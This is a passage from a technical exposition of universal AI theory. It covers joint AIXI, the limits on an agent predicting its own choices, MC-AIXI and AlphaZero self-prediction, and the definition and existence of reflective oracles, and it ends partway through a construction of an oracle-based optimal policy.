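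Wyeth and Hutter conclude that normalized joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever actions are taken, provided that the environment keeps returning percepts. The theorem requires the next percept to be a computable function of the history. It is computable here because the environment is deterministic and lower semicomputable, so we can compute increasing lower bounds on each possible percept's probability until one passes 1/2.

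This result doesn't cover the noisy buttons because their rewards are random. It is an open problem whether the normalized mixture learns random environments under adversarial actions, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. The theorem also gives no rate of learning, unlike the limit of 100 wrong guesses for a program of weight $2^{-100}$.

Another remedy is to turn each hypothesis into an environment first and then average the environments. Joint AIXI instead combines complete hypotheses about histories first and then computes how percepts depend on actions. Wyeth and Hutter show that the mixture of environments dominates both AIXI's and joint AIXI's mixtures, so it learns the copying environment under any sequence of actions. But its weights depend only on how well the hypotheses predicted percepts, so an agent that used it would not learn from its own actions which hypotheses describe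 them. Actions were included in the hypotheses to make that learning possible.

### Whether joint AIXI defeats itself

The negative theorem shows that a damaging sequence of actions exists, but not that joint AIXI would ever choose it. Such a sequence must be uncomputable, because the mixture $\xi_U$ learns any computable history. In the copying environment, an agent that settled on always choosing 1 would receive the highest reward at every step. Its history would be an endless string of ones, which the mixture predicts almost perfectly.

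Joint AIXI might not settle on that, because the theory does not guarantee that it explores well or that its early expectations are sensible. In richer environments its actions might follow no computable pattern. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments. To match the known results for AIXI, they would need to show that joint AIXI quickly learns every lower semicomputable environment, including random ones, from the actions it actually takes.

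## Computing time: whether an agent can predict a choice before making it

Deliberation and prediction can compete for time in an agent with a deadline, but not in Joint AIXI, which has unlimited computing power to learn from its own actions. Wyeth tried to apply AIXI to such problems by imagining a version that sends a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoner, but decided that AIXI's computing power left little of interest to say. The arguments about time therefore concern agents with limited computing power, such as AIXI*tl* and the programs people run. Unlike Levi's thesis, these arguments are about what an agent can compute.

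### Running oneself in advance

Suppose a procedure $D$ tries to find out what it will do by running itself, and that it finishes after $T$ steps in total.

1. $D$ begins by simulating $D$ on the same problem, from the first step to the last.
2. Each simulated step takes at least one real step, so the simulation takes at least $T$ steps.
3. $D$ then needs at least one more step to act on the result.
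4. So $D$ takes at least $T+1$ steps, which contradicts the assumption that it takes $T$.

The assumption that $D$ finishes was wrong. The simulated copy begins by simulating a copy of its own, which does the same, so no copy ever makes a choice. A faster computer would run through the copies more quickly but would still never finish.

The second step holds for simulations, but some predictions don't require simulation. If a program counts to a billion and then answers "yes", anyone who has read its code can predict the answer without counting. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) gives the example of astronomers, who predict the orbit of a gas planet without tracking its molecules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if it allows no such shortcut, and suspects that human decisions are like this. Krumm and Müller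 conjecture that a universal computer can reproduce the output of most programs only through some form of step-by-step simulation, even if it has plenty of time. They have not proved this, and they spend much of the paper trying to state it precisely. So the regress rules out complete self-simulation, but a particular agent might still have a faster way to find out what it will choose.

### Doing the opposite

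Another argument applies no matter how the predictor reaches its answer. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99 percent accuracy, and a test subject called Bob. If Bob learns that he has at least a 50 percent chance of doing something, he doesn't do it, and if he learns that the chance is lower, he does. The machine predicts Bob as well as it predicts anyone else until the researchers ask what he will do after seeing its prediction.

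Suppose the machine gives a probability that Bob will raise his hand. If it answers 80 percent, he keeps his hand down, an outcome the machine gave only 20 percent. If it answers 30 percent, he raises it. The machine never gives more than 50 percent to what Bob does, so answering with a probability instead of a yes or no doesn't help it predict him. This is Putnam's argument against a universal predictor, with Bob in place of the sequence of bits.

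Askell presents the puzzle as three assumptions that cannot all be true:

1. Some process accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
2. Some process, when it receives a prediction of its own behavior, always does something else.
3. The second process can use the first one and act on its answer.

We give up the first assumption in the halting problem and usually the second in the grandfather paradox, where we say that a time traveler cannot kill their own grandfather. To give up the third, we would have to suppose that the machine breaks down whenever the researchers try to show Bob its answer, and nothing explains why it would. Askell thinks the second assumption might fail if Bob is predicting himself. Perhaps he can't help foreseeing his act correctly in the moment between intending it and doing it, and so can't rebel against every prediction he makes. But Bob could easily follow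 his rule with somebody else's predictions, so the first assumption fails there.

The third assumption also depends on timing, because Bob can defy a prediction only if he gets it before he acts. If he has to act within a minute and the machine takes an hour, the machine may well be right. The argument therefore rules out a predictor that is always accurate and always answers in time for an agent like Bob to do the opposite. An agent with no wish to defy predictions can receive an accurate one in time and act as predicted. Askell is not very troubled by the limit, since it applies where the prediction affects what it predicts.

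### Lloyd's theorem about deadlines

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies the same reasoning to computing time. Imagine a numbered list of all *deciders*, programs that answer yes or no to numbered problems. Each one has a limit of $T$ steps, and silence counts as no. (Lloyd's example is a dog that must fight if it has not decided to flee by a certain point.) Now suppose that a general predictor could work out any decider's answer to any problem within the same limit. Its results would form a table, which might begin like this:

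| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Contrary decider | no | yes | no |

For problem 1, the contrary decider runs the predictor to find decider 1's answer, then outputs the opposite. It does the same with decider 2 for problem 2, and so on. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so if the predictor always meets the limit, the contrary decider does too, apart from small overheads. It must then be on the list, say at number 50. But on problem 50 it would have to output the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So no general predictor always meets the limit.

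A predictor with more time can succeed by running each decider for $T$ steps to see what it answers. Lloyd takes the method from a 1965 paper by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who showed that a computer can produce the contrary answers in time of order $T^2$. Their result is the origin of the *time hierarchy theorem*, which states that computers can solve more problems with sufficiently more time. If deciders have no deadline, predicting them requires solving the halting problem.

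Lloyd concludes from this that nobody can know in general what they will decide without a process at least as involved as the decision, and that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself. The theorem supports only the narrower claim that a single method that has to work for every decider and every problem must sometimes be too slow. It does not show that any particular decider is hard to predict, or that predicting people's decisions takes on average at least as much computation as making them, which the paper also claims.

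Lloyd's lunch orders are a counterexample. For years Lloyd would study the menu of a Santa Fe restaurant at length, feeling that anything was possible, and then order half a plate of chile rellenos. Lloyd's wife always knew what the order would be, presumably without having to simulate any of the deliberation.

The test in the paper's title consists of four questions to ask yourself. Do you make decisions? Do you make them by a process that a computer could simulate in principle? Can you at least partly simulate yourself and other deciders? Can you predict your own decisions beforehand? If you answer yes to the first three and no to the last, you probably believe you have free will. If you answer yes to all four, Lloyd says you are lying. That is too harsh, because the theorem only prevents you from reliably predicting *all* your decisions before you make them, and someone who knows they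 always order the same lunch can predict that choice.

### What a deadline leaves possible

An agent can still have a statistical model of itself. Counting how often it has done something takes far less time than simulating its whole deliberation. Such a model will sometimes be wrong, but Lloyd notes that better methods can lower the failure rate. Such a model may also be all the agent needs. The robot in the radioactive room only had to learn that half its presses went wrong, which it could do without simulating its circuits.

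An outside observer with a fast enough computer can predict a choice before the agent makes it. In a thought experiment by Krumm and Müller, a cook named John Smith chooses each morning from thousands of possible breakfasts. One night, scientists scan his apartment, including his brain, and start a perfect simulation of it on a computer locked in a safe. If the simulation is fast, they know what he will make before he does. If it is slow, they open the safe in the afternoon and find that the computer got his breakfast right. John can't defy the prediction in either case, because he hasn't seen it.

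Krumm and Müller use the example to argue that the speed of a prediction does not affect whether John is free. Speed does matter if John wants to use the prediction himself, for instance to buy the cranberries, because he then needs the result before breakfast.

An agent may also be able to predict its later choices. If it has a spare hour today, it can simulate a minute of tomorrow's deliberation, provided that it can guess what it will know by then and won't deliberately act against the prediction when it remembers it. But if it uses its full allowance of $T$ steps on every decision, simulating tomorrow's decision would take all of today's $T$ steps and leave none for today's decision. AIXI can plan all its later choices in advance only because it has no deadline. An agent with a deadline has to replace most of that plan with a rougher approximation.

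### How AIXI*tl* chooses

Hutter writes that the best result imaginable would be an agent that takes at most $t$ steps per action and is at least as intelligent as every other program with the same limit. He thinks such an agent may not exist, just as no computable predictor covers all the computable ones. AIXI*tl* is his more modest alternative. It works as follows:

1. Before its first action, it checks every string of a certain length to see whether it is a valid proof that some program never overstates the reward it can expect. It keeps the programs that have such a proof.
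2. It discards any program longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each step, it runs all the remaining programs for up to $t$ steps each. Every program proposes an action and states how much reward it expects. A program that runs out of time gets a score of 0.
4. It takes the action that comes with the highest stated reward.

The proofs prevent AIXI*tl* from selecting a bad program because it overstates its expected reward. There can be about $2^l$ programs, so if $l$ were only 20 and each program ran for a second, AIXI*tl* would need about twelve days per action. Checking the proofs beforehand would typically take much longer.

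AIXI*tl* is short enough to be one of the programs it runs, but it is too slow. Its code has to specify the search and the limits, so its length grows only with the logarithm of those limits and can easily be less than $l$ bits. But none of the programs can repeat AIXI*tl*'s search within $t$ steps.

AIXI*tl* also does not predict its own later behavior. Each program's stated reward is based on the same program continuing to choose the actions, but AIXI*tl* may switch to a different program at the next step and abandon the plan it was following.

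### Learning a model of oneself

The online post *World-models containing self-models* argues that self-modeling should not be very hard for computable agents, which can learn about themselves along with the rest of the world. It begins with an ordinary planning system that fails to model itself. The system learns to predict the next state and reward from a state of the world and an action, then plans by searching a tree of possible actions. One action gives a fairly large reward but forces the system to do nothing for the rest of the episode.

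Suppose an episode has ten steps and the system can get a reward of 1 at each step. At the first step only, it can instead press a button that gives a reward of 3 but forces it to do nothing for the rest of the episode, for a reward of 0 at each step. The model correctly learns that pressing the button gives 3 and doing nothing gives 0. But the tree search still evaluates the button as if the system could choose freely afterward, so it values the button at $3+9=12$ and the alternative at 10. The system presses the button and gets 3. It can repeat this in every episode, because its model's predictions are always correct. AIXI makes the same mistake in the radioactive room when its history records the actions it carried out.

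The post's remedy is a second model, which predicts the next state from the present state alone. Since the next state depends partly on what the system does, this model implicitly learns the system's behavior. To evaluate an action, the system uses the first model for one step and the second model for the remaining steps. The second model predicts nine steps of doing nothing after the button is pressed, so pressing it is worth 3 and the system does not press it.

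A commenter on the post objected that this only postpones the problem. An agent that runs every hypothesis of up to $l$ bits for up to $t$ steps needs about $2^l\cdot t$ steps, so each hypothesis has only $t$ steps to model an agent that takes $2^l\cdot t$. The programs in AIXI*tl* likewise get far fewer steps than AIXI*tl* itself takes. The commenter also pointed out that the second model ignores the agent's source code, so the agent can't discover that a feature of the code will matter later until that part of the code runs.

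The post's author agreed that evaluating hypotheses about oneself would require a way to assign probabilities to the results of unfinished computations, which researchers call *logical uncertainty*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) similarly argues that an embedded agent needs more than an approximation of AIXI, because some of the problems it faces are different in kind, and self-reference is a major one.

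The objection holds for hypotheses that reproduce the agent's whole computation, but the button example doesn't require one. The second model only has to learn, from many past examples, that the system does nothing after pressing the button. The missing theory would matter if the agent had to predict what it would do in a situation unlike any in its past, or after a change to its code.

### Planning and learning in MC-AIXI

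*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) describes a version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary workstation and learns simple games from scratch. Its learning component, which is separate from its planning component, predicts the next percept bit by bit from the most recent part of the history. It averages over a vast number of small models, using a technique called *context tree weighting* that avoids running them one at a time. The agent adds each action to the history but doesn't adjust its estimates to predict actions, so they are inputs in the program, as they are in AIXI's formula.

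The planning component explores the tree of possible futures by sampling. In each simulation, it starts from the present and follows branches that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. When it reaches the edge of the explored part of the tree, it performs a *rollout*, choosing actions at random until the planning horizon. It then uses the total reward to update its estimates for the branches it followed. The agent repeats this until its time is up, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

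The amount of computation required varies widely between tasks. In a maze with four cells, the agent played almost optimally with 250 simulations per action, which took 0.1 seconds. In a game where it had to listen for a tiger behind one of two doors, it needed 25,000 simulations and more than ten seconds.

The agent has to plan again after every percept. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, object that pure planning wastes all the effort of the previous step. This is slightly overstated for MC-AIXI, which, as Veness and colleagues note, can keep the part of the search tree that follows from the action it took and the percept it received. But MC-AIXI discards the rest, so if a similar situation comes up a hundred steps later, it has to search again from the beginning.

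Veness and colleagues tested a way to reuse some of this work. They trained a second predictor on the actions that the search chose and used its predictions in place of random actions in the rollouts. This clearly improved the agent's performance in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, and results in other games were similar. Catt and colleagues later compared the two kinds of rollout in five games, with 500 simulations per action. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps.

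| Game | Random rollouts | Rollouts that predict the agent's own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Simplified poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

The paper reports no significant difference in the last two games. Each agent played each game only once, so the exact figures should be given little weight, but the gains in the first three are large. A likely reason is that a mouse moving at random keeps bumping into walls, with a penalty of 10 each time, so a random rollout is a poor guide to what a sensible mouse would earn from the same position.

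Self-prediction is useful here because the agent is short of time, although on the economic reading of "crowds out" a deadline ought to leave no room for it. Veness and colleagues point out that with enough simulations, the explored tree reaches the planning horizon everywhere and the agent no longer uses rollouts. It then arrives at the same values whether its rollouts were random or well informed. With unlimited time, predicting its own actions would therefore not improve its plans.

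### Training a network to predict its own search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, relies on self-prediction much more heavily. So does its successor MuZero, which also learns its own model of the game. Catt and colleagues describe both as *distilling* the results of planning into a neural network. Roughly, the process is:

1. The network looks at a position and quickly gives each possible move a probability.
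2. A tree search uses these probabilities to decide which moves to examine most closely.
3. The program plays a move that the search favors.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's preferences.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.4, but the search finds a flaw in A and spends three quarters of its simulations on B. Training then moves the network toward 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. When a similar position comes up, the search starts with B and can use its time to look further ahead. Because the network keeps a summary of earlier searches, the agent doesn't have to repeat them as a pure planner would.

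The network therefore predicts the program's choice before the program makes it, and in much less time. It avoids the regress because it doesn't simulate the search, and it avoids the contradiction because the search isn't designed to prove it wrong, although the search often does so by finding a better move. If the network were always right, the program could stop searching. Catt and colleagues note that this method succeeded in practice without much theory to explain when it leads to optimal behavior, and they proposed Self-AIXI partly to supply that theory.

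These programs learn to predict what their search will choose, which may differ from what the machine does. If radiation changed some of AlphaZero's moves before they reached the board, training on the search's preferences would not teach the network about the fault. The MC-AIXI agent with informed rollouts has the same limitation. More computing time would not remove it, because the tree search would still assume that the agent can always take the best action.

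## Reflective oracles: answering questions about machines that consult them

An agent cannot predict itself, even with unlimited time, if its behavior is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, as AIXI's is. Giving the hypotheses more computing power does not help if the agent then needs still more to plan with them. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that avoids this problem by answering questions about the output probabilities of machines, including machines that consult the same oracle.

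### Coin tosses and queries

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer program. A *probabilistic* Turing machine also has an endless supply of random bits, so its output can vary from run to run. We write $\lambda_T(\alpha\mid x)$ for the probability that machine $T$, given input $x$, halts with output symbol $\alpha$. When the input is a history, these probabilities describe a policy if the output is the next action, or an environment if the output is the next percept.

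The probabilities of a machine's outputs need not add up to 1, because the machine may run forever. Suppose a machine tosses two coins. It outputs "left" if the first lands heads, outputs "right" if they land tails and then heads, and loops forever if both land tails. It then outputs "left" with probability 0.5, "right" with probability 0.25, and nothing with probability 0.25. Like Solomonoff's mixture, such output probabilities are lower semicomputable.

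An oracle is an extra component that the machine can consult in a single step. The machine writes a question on a special tape, receives "yes" or "no", and continues. The theory defines which answers are correct but does not specify how anything could produce them.

### Why a halting oracle does not help

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and that each has the other's source code. If the second player can work out that the first will choose heads, it chooses tails. But if the first can work that out, it chooses tails as well. No pair of definite choices is consistent with both players predicting correctly, and if each tries to predict the other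 by running its code, neither program ever finishes.

A halting oracle, which reports whether any ordinary program halts, would let a player predict an ordinary program. But the opponent also has the oracle, and a halting oracle does not cover programs that use one. Jessica Taylor gives a short proof in the post *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*. Suppose some machine $M$ could use a halting oracle to decide whether any machine with the same oracle halts. Then we could build a machine $T$ that runs $M$ on $T$'s own code, which a theorem of Stephen Kleene guarantees $T$ can obtain. If $M$ outputs that $T$ halts, $T$ runs forever, and if $M$ outputs that $T$ runs forever, $T$ halts, so $M$ is wrong in both cases.

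A stronger oracle could answer questions about $T$, but it could not answer the same questions about machines with access to it. Putnam's argument against universal predictors likewise applies again to each stronger oracle, and Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that the argument holds for any oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question.

### The definition

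A reflective oracle escapes the ladder by sometimes answering at random. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, a query names a machine $T$, an input $x$, a symbol $\alpha$ and a threshold $p$, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. Roughly, it asks whether $T$ outputs $\alpha$ on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$. Write $O_\alpha(T,x,p)$ for the probability that the oracle answers "yes", and $\lambda^O_T$ for the output probabilities of $T$ when it runs with access to $O$. The oracle is *reflective* if, for every machine and input, there are numbers $q_\alpha$, one for each symbol, such that

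$$\sum_\alpha q_\alpha=1,\qquad q_\alpha\ge\lambda^O_T(\alpha\mid x),$$

$$O_\alpha(T,x,p)=1\ \text{ if } p<q_\alpha,\qquad O_\alpha(T,x,p)=0\ \text{ if } p>q_\alpha .$$

The oracle must answer "yes" if the threshold is below $q_\alpha$ and "no" if the threshold is above $q_\alpha$. If the two are equal, it may give either answer or randomize between them with any probability, independently for each query.

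If $T$ is certain to halt with one of the symbols, its output probabilities already add up to 1, so each $q_\alpha$ must equal the true probability. Suppose a machine outputs "left" with probability 0.7 and "right" with probability 0.3. When asked about "left", the oracle answers "yes" at a threshold of 0.69 and "no" at 0.71. Its answer is unconstrained only at exactly 0.7.

The definition is circular, since $\lambda^O_T$ depends on the oracle's answers and the answers depend on $\lambda^O_T$. It states a condition that an oracle has to meet, but not how to compute such an oracle. It is not obvious that any oracle meets this condition, because some machines can be built to make the oracle's answers wrong.

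### A machine that contradicts the oracle

A machine could ask the oracle whether the machine itself is more than 50 percent likely to output "left", then output "right" if the answer is "yes" and "left" if the answer is "no". Meulemans and colleagues call this a "liar" machine, after the paradox of the sentence "This sentence is false".

The machine always halts, so the $q$ for "left" must equal its true probability of outputting "left", which is the probability that the oracle answers "no". We can test each possible behavior of the oracle against the definition:

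| Probability that the oracle answers "yes" | Probability that the machine outputs "left" | Answer the definition requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always "no" |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | always "no" |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | anything |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | always "yes" |
| 0 | 1 | always "yes" |

Always answering "yes" makes "left" impossible, and always answering "no" makes it certain, so either answer is wrong. Tossing an uneven coin also fails, because it puts the probability of "left" on one side of the threshold, where the definition requires a definite answer. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query by tossing a fair coin.

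The coin is fair only because the threshold is 1/2. If the machine asks whether it is more than 90 percent likely to output "left" and again does the opposite of the answer, the oracle has to answer "yes" with probability 0.1, so the machine outputs "left" with probability 0.9, exactly at the threshold.

Bob, the test subject who defied every forecast, could see the predicted number itself. A reflective oracle only tells the liar machine how that number compares with a threshold, and its answer is random at the one threshold where a reliable answer would let the machine contradict it. The oracle correctly gives the machine a one-half probability of outputting "left", but it can't predict the output of a particular run, because that depends on how the oracle's own coin lands.

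### Machines that never answer

The two-coin machine outputs "left" with probability 0.5 and "right" with probability 0.25, and otherwise loops. The definition requires the two $q$ values to add up to 1 without either falling below the true probability, so $q_{\text{left}}$ can be anything from 0.5 to 0.75, and "right" gets the rest. For example, the oracle might complete the machine's distribution by adding 0.1 of the missing 0.25 to "left" and 0.15 to "right", and the resulting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are called the *completion* of the machine.

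Completion has the same purpose as Solomonoff's normalization, which would always give "left" two thirds here. A reflective oracle has no such fixed rule. If a machine never outputs anything on some input, the oracle can give the possible output symbols any probabilities that add up to 1. It can also complete two machines differently even if their output probabilities are identical, because a query refers to a machine's code.

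Leike and colleagues used a looser definition. In this example, it let the oracle answer at random for any threshold between 0.5 and 0.75, with no single cutoff. This works for two symbols but is hard to extend to more. Wyeth and colleagues returned to the stricter 2015 definition and extended it to any finite set of symbols.

They also sorted the symbols into types, an addition that Wyeth lists in the announcement *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*. An agent outputs actions and an environment outputs percepts, so the $q$ values should add up to 1 over the actions for a policy and over the percepts for an environment. A single oracle handles both types, because two separate oracles would each have to answer questions about machines that consult the other. It treats an output of the wrong type as if the machine had never halted.

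### Finding the probability without running the machine

A machine can find $q$ as closely as it likes by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. If $q_{\text{left}}$ is 0.6, the search begins like this:

| Threshold | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | no | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | no | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 0.5625 | yes | 0.5625 to 0.625 |

After twenty queries the range is narrower than one millionth. If a threshold equals $q$, the answer may be random, but either answer leaves $q$ at one end of the remaining range, and later queries narrow the range toward that end.

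The search uses only the machine's code, which is written into the query, and never runs the machine. It therefore works for a machine that loops forever. A machine can also use it on itself without starting the endless series of copies that makes self-simulation fail.

Searching more carefully doesn't help the liar machine. Suppose it uses repeated queries to narrow its own probability of "left" to a tiny range, then outputs "right" if the range is above 1/2 and "left" if it is below. The probability is still exactly 1/2, so when the first query asks whether it is above 1/2, the oracle answers by tossing a coin. If the answer is "yes", the range ends up just above 1/2, and if it is "no", just below. The later queries narrow the range but don't change which side of 1/2 it is on.

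The same search can turn an unreliable machine into a reliable one. A new machine draws a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, while narrowing the range for $q_{\text{left}}$. It outputs "left" as soon as the number is certain to lie below $q_{\text{left}}$, and "right" as soon as the number is certain to lie above it. This machine halts with probability 1 and outputs "left" with probability exactly $q_{\text{left}}$.

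With a reflective oracle, predicting machines that use the oracle does not require a more powerful kind of machine. Kusum notes that whenever a machine with the oracle can compute a set of next-bit probabilities, another machine with the same oracle can produce bits with those probabilities. So if an agent computes its predictions with the oracle, any agent that considers all machines with that oracle has those predictions among its hypotheses.

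### Why a reflective oracle exists

Other machines lead to harder equations than the liar machine does. If a machine asks the liar's question twice and outputs "right" only when both answers are "yes", the oracle has to answer "yes" with probability $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71. Machines can also ask about each other in long chains and loops. A reflective oracle has to satisfy the equations for infinitely many machines at once.

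Fallenstein and colleagues proved that this is possible. For simplicity they let machines output only 0 or 1, and they describe a candidate oracle by two infinite lists of numbers. The list *query* gives the probability that the oracle answers "yes" to each question. The list *eval* gives each machine a probability of outputting 1. The proof counts a machine that is partway through its work as a machine in its own right, so the lists have to fit together one step at a time:

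- If the machine halts with output 1, its eval is 1, and if it halts with output 0, its eval is 0.
- If the machine takes an ordinary step, its eval equals that of the machine it turns into.
- If it tosses a coin, its eval is the average for the two machines it might turn into.
- If it consults the oracle, its eval is again an average, weighted by the probability in query that the answer is "yes".
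- If a machine's eval is above the threshold in a question, the query entry is 1. If it is below, the entry is 0. If they are equal, the entry can be anything from 0 to 1.

Applying these rules to any pair of lists gives new entries. The last rule sometimes leaves a choice, so the result is a set of acceptable new pairs. A pair that belongs to the set it produces is a *fixed point*, meaning its two lists agree with each other.

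A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions in 1952, guarantees a fixed point under certain conditions. One is that every set of acceptable pairs must be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members. Random answers make this possible. When eval equals the threshold, the oracle may answer randomly, so the acceptable entries fill the interval from 0 to 1, which is convex. If the oracle could not randomize, only 0 and 1 would be acceptable. That set is not convex, so the theorem would not apply, and the liar machine would have no solution.

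At a fixed point, a machine's eval is at least the probability that it outputs 1 within any given number of steps, and at most the probability that it has not output 0 by then. Eval therefore has the properties that the definition requires of $q$. Completion is arbitrary because the rules only require a machine that loops forever to have the same eval at every point of the loop, and any value from 0 to 1 satisfies this.

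Fallenstein and colleagues turn a finite set of questions into a game whose Nash equilibria give consistent answers, provided that the questions' machines consult the oracle only a limited number of times and only about questions in the set. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The liar machine needs three players. The main player chooses the oracle's answer, a second player tries to copy the main player's probabilities, and a third plays a version of Matching Pennies that keeps the copy accurate. The main player always gets 1/2 for answering "no". For answering "yes", it gets 1 if the copying player answers "no" and 0 otherwise. If both always answered "yes", the main player would get 0 and would do better to switch to "no". If both always answered "no", it could raise its payoff to 1 by switching to "yes". In equilibrium, the main player and the copying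 player each answer "yes" half the time.

### Some reflective oracles are limit-computable

The general existence proof gives no way to construct an oracle. It was not even clear that its answers would fit anywhere in the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that a reflective oracle can be limit-computable, which puts it just one level above ordinary computation. Their algorithm builds the oracle by trial and error:

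1. Put all possible queries in a list.
2. At stage $k$, choose provisional answers to the first $k$ queries. Each answer is a probability of "yes", rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$.
3. Run the machines in those queries for $k$ steps, using the provisional answers whenever they consult the oracle, and add up the probabilities of their outputs. Reject the answers if they conflict with these totals.
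4. If the answers pass, go on to stage $k+1$, where each earlier answer may move by at most $2^{-(k+1)}$. If no set of answers at the next stage passes, go back and try a different one.

Suppose one query is whether a certain machine outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and the machine calculates for a million steps and then outputs 0. The algorithm may work with the answer "yes" for a very long time before it has run the machine for a million steps, finds the conflict and has to backtrack.

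The search cannot get stuck, because a reflective oracle exists by the 2015 theorem, and its rounded answers would pass every test. Each stage has only finitely many possible sets of answers, so the algorithm can return to it only finitely often. Every answer therefore converges. But nobody watching the algorithm could tell whether the current answers were nearly right or about to change.

A reflective oracle does not necessarily reveal whether a program halts. Consider a machine that runs some program and outputs 1 if the program ever halts. If the program halts, the oracle must answer as if the output 1 were certain. If the program never halts, the machine outputs nothing, and the oracle may answer as if the machine had any output distribution. That includes one in which 1 is certain, so a "yes" does not show that the program halts.

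Leike and colleagues prove that no single method for deciding halting works with every reflective oracle. If one did, a machine with their limit-computable oracle could use it to compute deterministically what that oracle would output about the machine itself. The machine could then always do the opposite. The liar machine fails to contradict the oracle only because it has to query the oracle, which randomizes its answer each time. A similar argument shows that no reflective oracle is computable.

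Taylor's post examines a simpler task of the same kind, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson named the *consistent guessing problem*. Given a program that may answer "true", answer "false" or never answer, the task is to guess its answer, and any guess is correct if it never answers. Taylor proves that this is strictly easier than the halting problem. A commenter traces this to the low basis theorem and adds that the theorem also covers reflective oracles. Some of them are "low", which means that deciding whether machines with the oracle halt is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. By contrast, deciding whether machines with a halting oracle halt is harder than the ordinary halting problem.

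### Many oracles, and what the choice affects

The definition allows more than one oracle and doesn't specify which to use. For example, we can change the liar machine so that it outputs "left" when the oracle answers "yes" and "right" when it answers "no". An oracle that always answers "yes" is then correct, because its answer makes "left" certain. One that always answers "no" is also correct, because its answer makes "left" impossible. An oracle that answers by flipping a fair coin satisfies the definition too.

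Machines that never halt constrain a reflective oracle far less. Wyeth and colleagues show that one can choose such a machine, complete it with any probability distribution, and still find a reflective oracle that agrees with the choice. Every distribution, even an uncomputable one, is therefore computable with some reflective oracle, so some reflective oracles are not limit-computable. No single oracle makes every distribution computable, because there are more distributions than machines.

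The choice of oracle makes no difference to machines that always halt and never consult it, since their $q$ values equal their true probabilities. Every computable distribution is therefore available with every reflective oracle, but it is an open question whether any other distributions are. Wyeth and colleagues also leave open how special reflective oracles are among the possible solutions to the grain of truth problem. The trial-and-error algorithm produces a particular oracle, but which one may depend on the order in which it lists the queries and tries the answers.

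In games, the players' actions can depend on which reflective oracle they consult. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who each consult the oracle to find their best action always end up in a Nash equilibrium. Every equilibrium of a game can be reached with some reflective oracle. Matching Pennies has only one equilibrium, in which both players choose at random, so every reflective oracle leads to it. But suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each has to keep left or right. They pass safely if they choose the same side and crash if they don't. With one oracle both keep left, with another both keep right, and with a third each tosses a coin and they crash half the time.

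This works only if the players share an oracle. Suppose one driver's oracle predicts that everyone will keep left and the other's predicts that everyone will keep right. Both oracles are reflective, but the drivers still crash, because each oracle's guarantee covers only drivers who consult it. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for separate players, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. They consider it reasonable for an agent predicting itself, which can use one oracle for its beliefs about both its own behavior and its environment.

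## AIXI with a reflective oracle

A reflective oracle lets machines predict one another, but an agent also has to choose an action, and AIXI's choices are harder to compute than its hypotheses. This is partly because two actions can have equal value, and increasingly accurate estimates never establish that the values are equal. Wyeth and colleagues prove that a machine with a reflective oracle can still follow an exactly optimal policy, which other machines with the same oracle can then predict.

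### Settling a choice with one question

Suppose a machine with the oracle can estimate an environment's probabilities to any chosen precision. It can then estimate the value of each action by working through the planning tree to some depth. Rewards beyond that depth lie between 0 and 1 and are discounted, so the machine can calculate the most they could add. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, rewards after the first 44 steps make up less than 1 percent of the possible total.

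If going left is worth 0.7 and going right is worth 0.4, estimates accurate to within 0.05 show that left is better. If both are worth 0.5, no precision is enough. The agent therefore doesn't compare the estimates directly. It writes down the code of a second machine, $C$, which outputs "left" with probability

$$\frac{V(\text{left})-V(\text{right})+1}{2}$$

and otherwise outputs "right". Here that probability is $(0.7-0.4+1)/2=0.65$. The agent asks the oracle whether $C$ outputs "left" with probability greater than 1/2, then goes left if the answer is "yes" and right if it is "no".

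| Value of left | Value of right | Probability that $C$ outputs "left" | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.65 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.35 | no |
| 0.501 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either, possibly at random |

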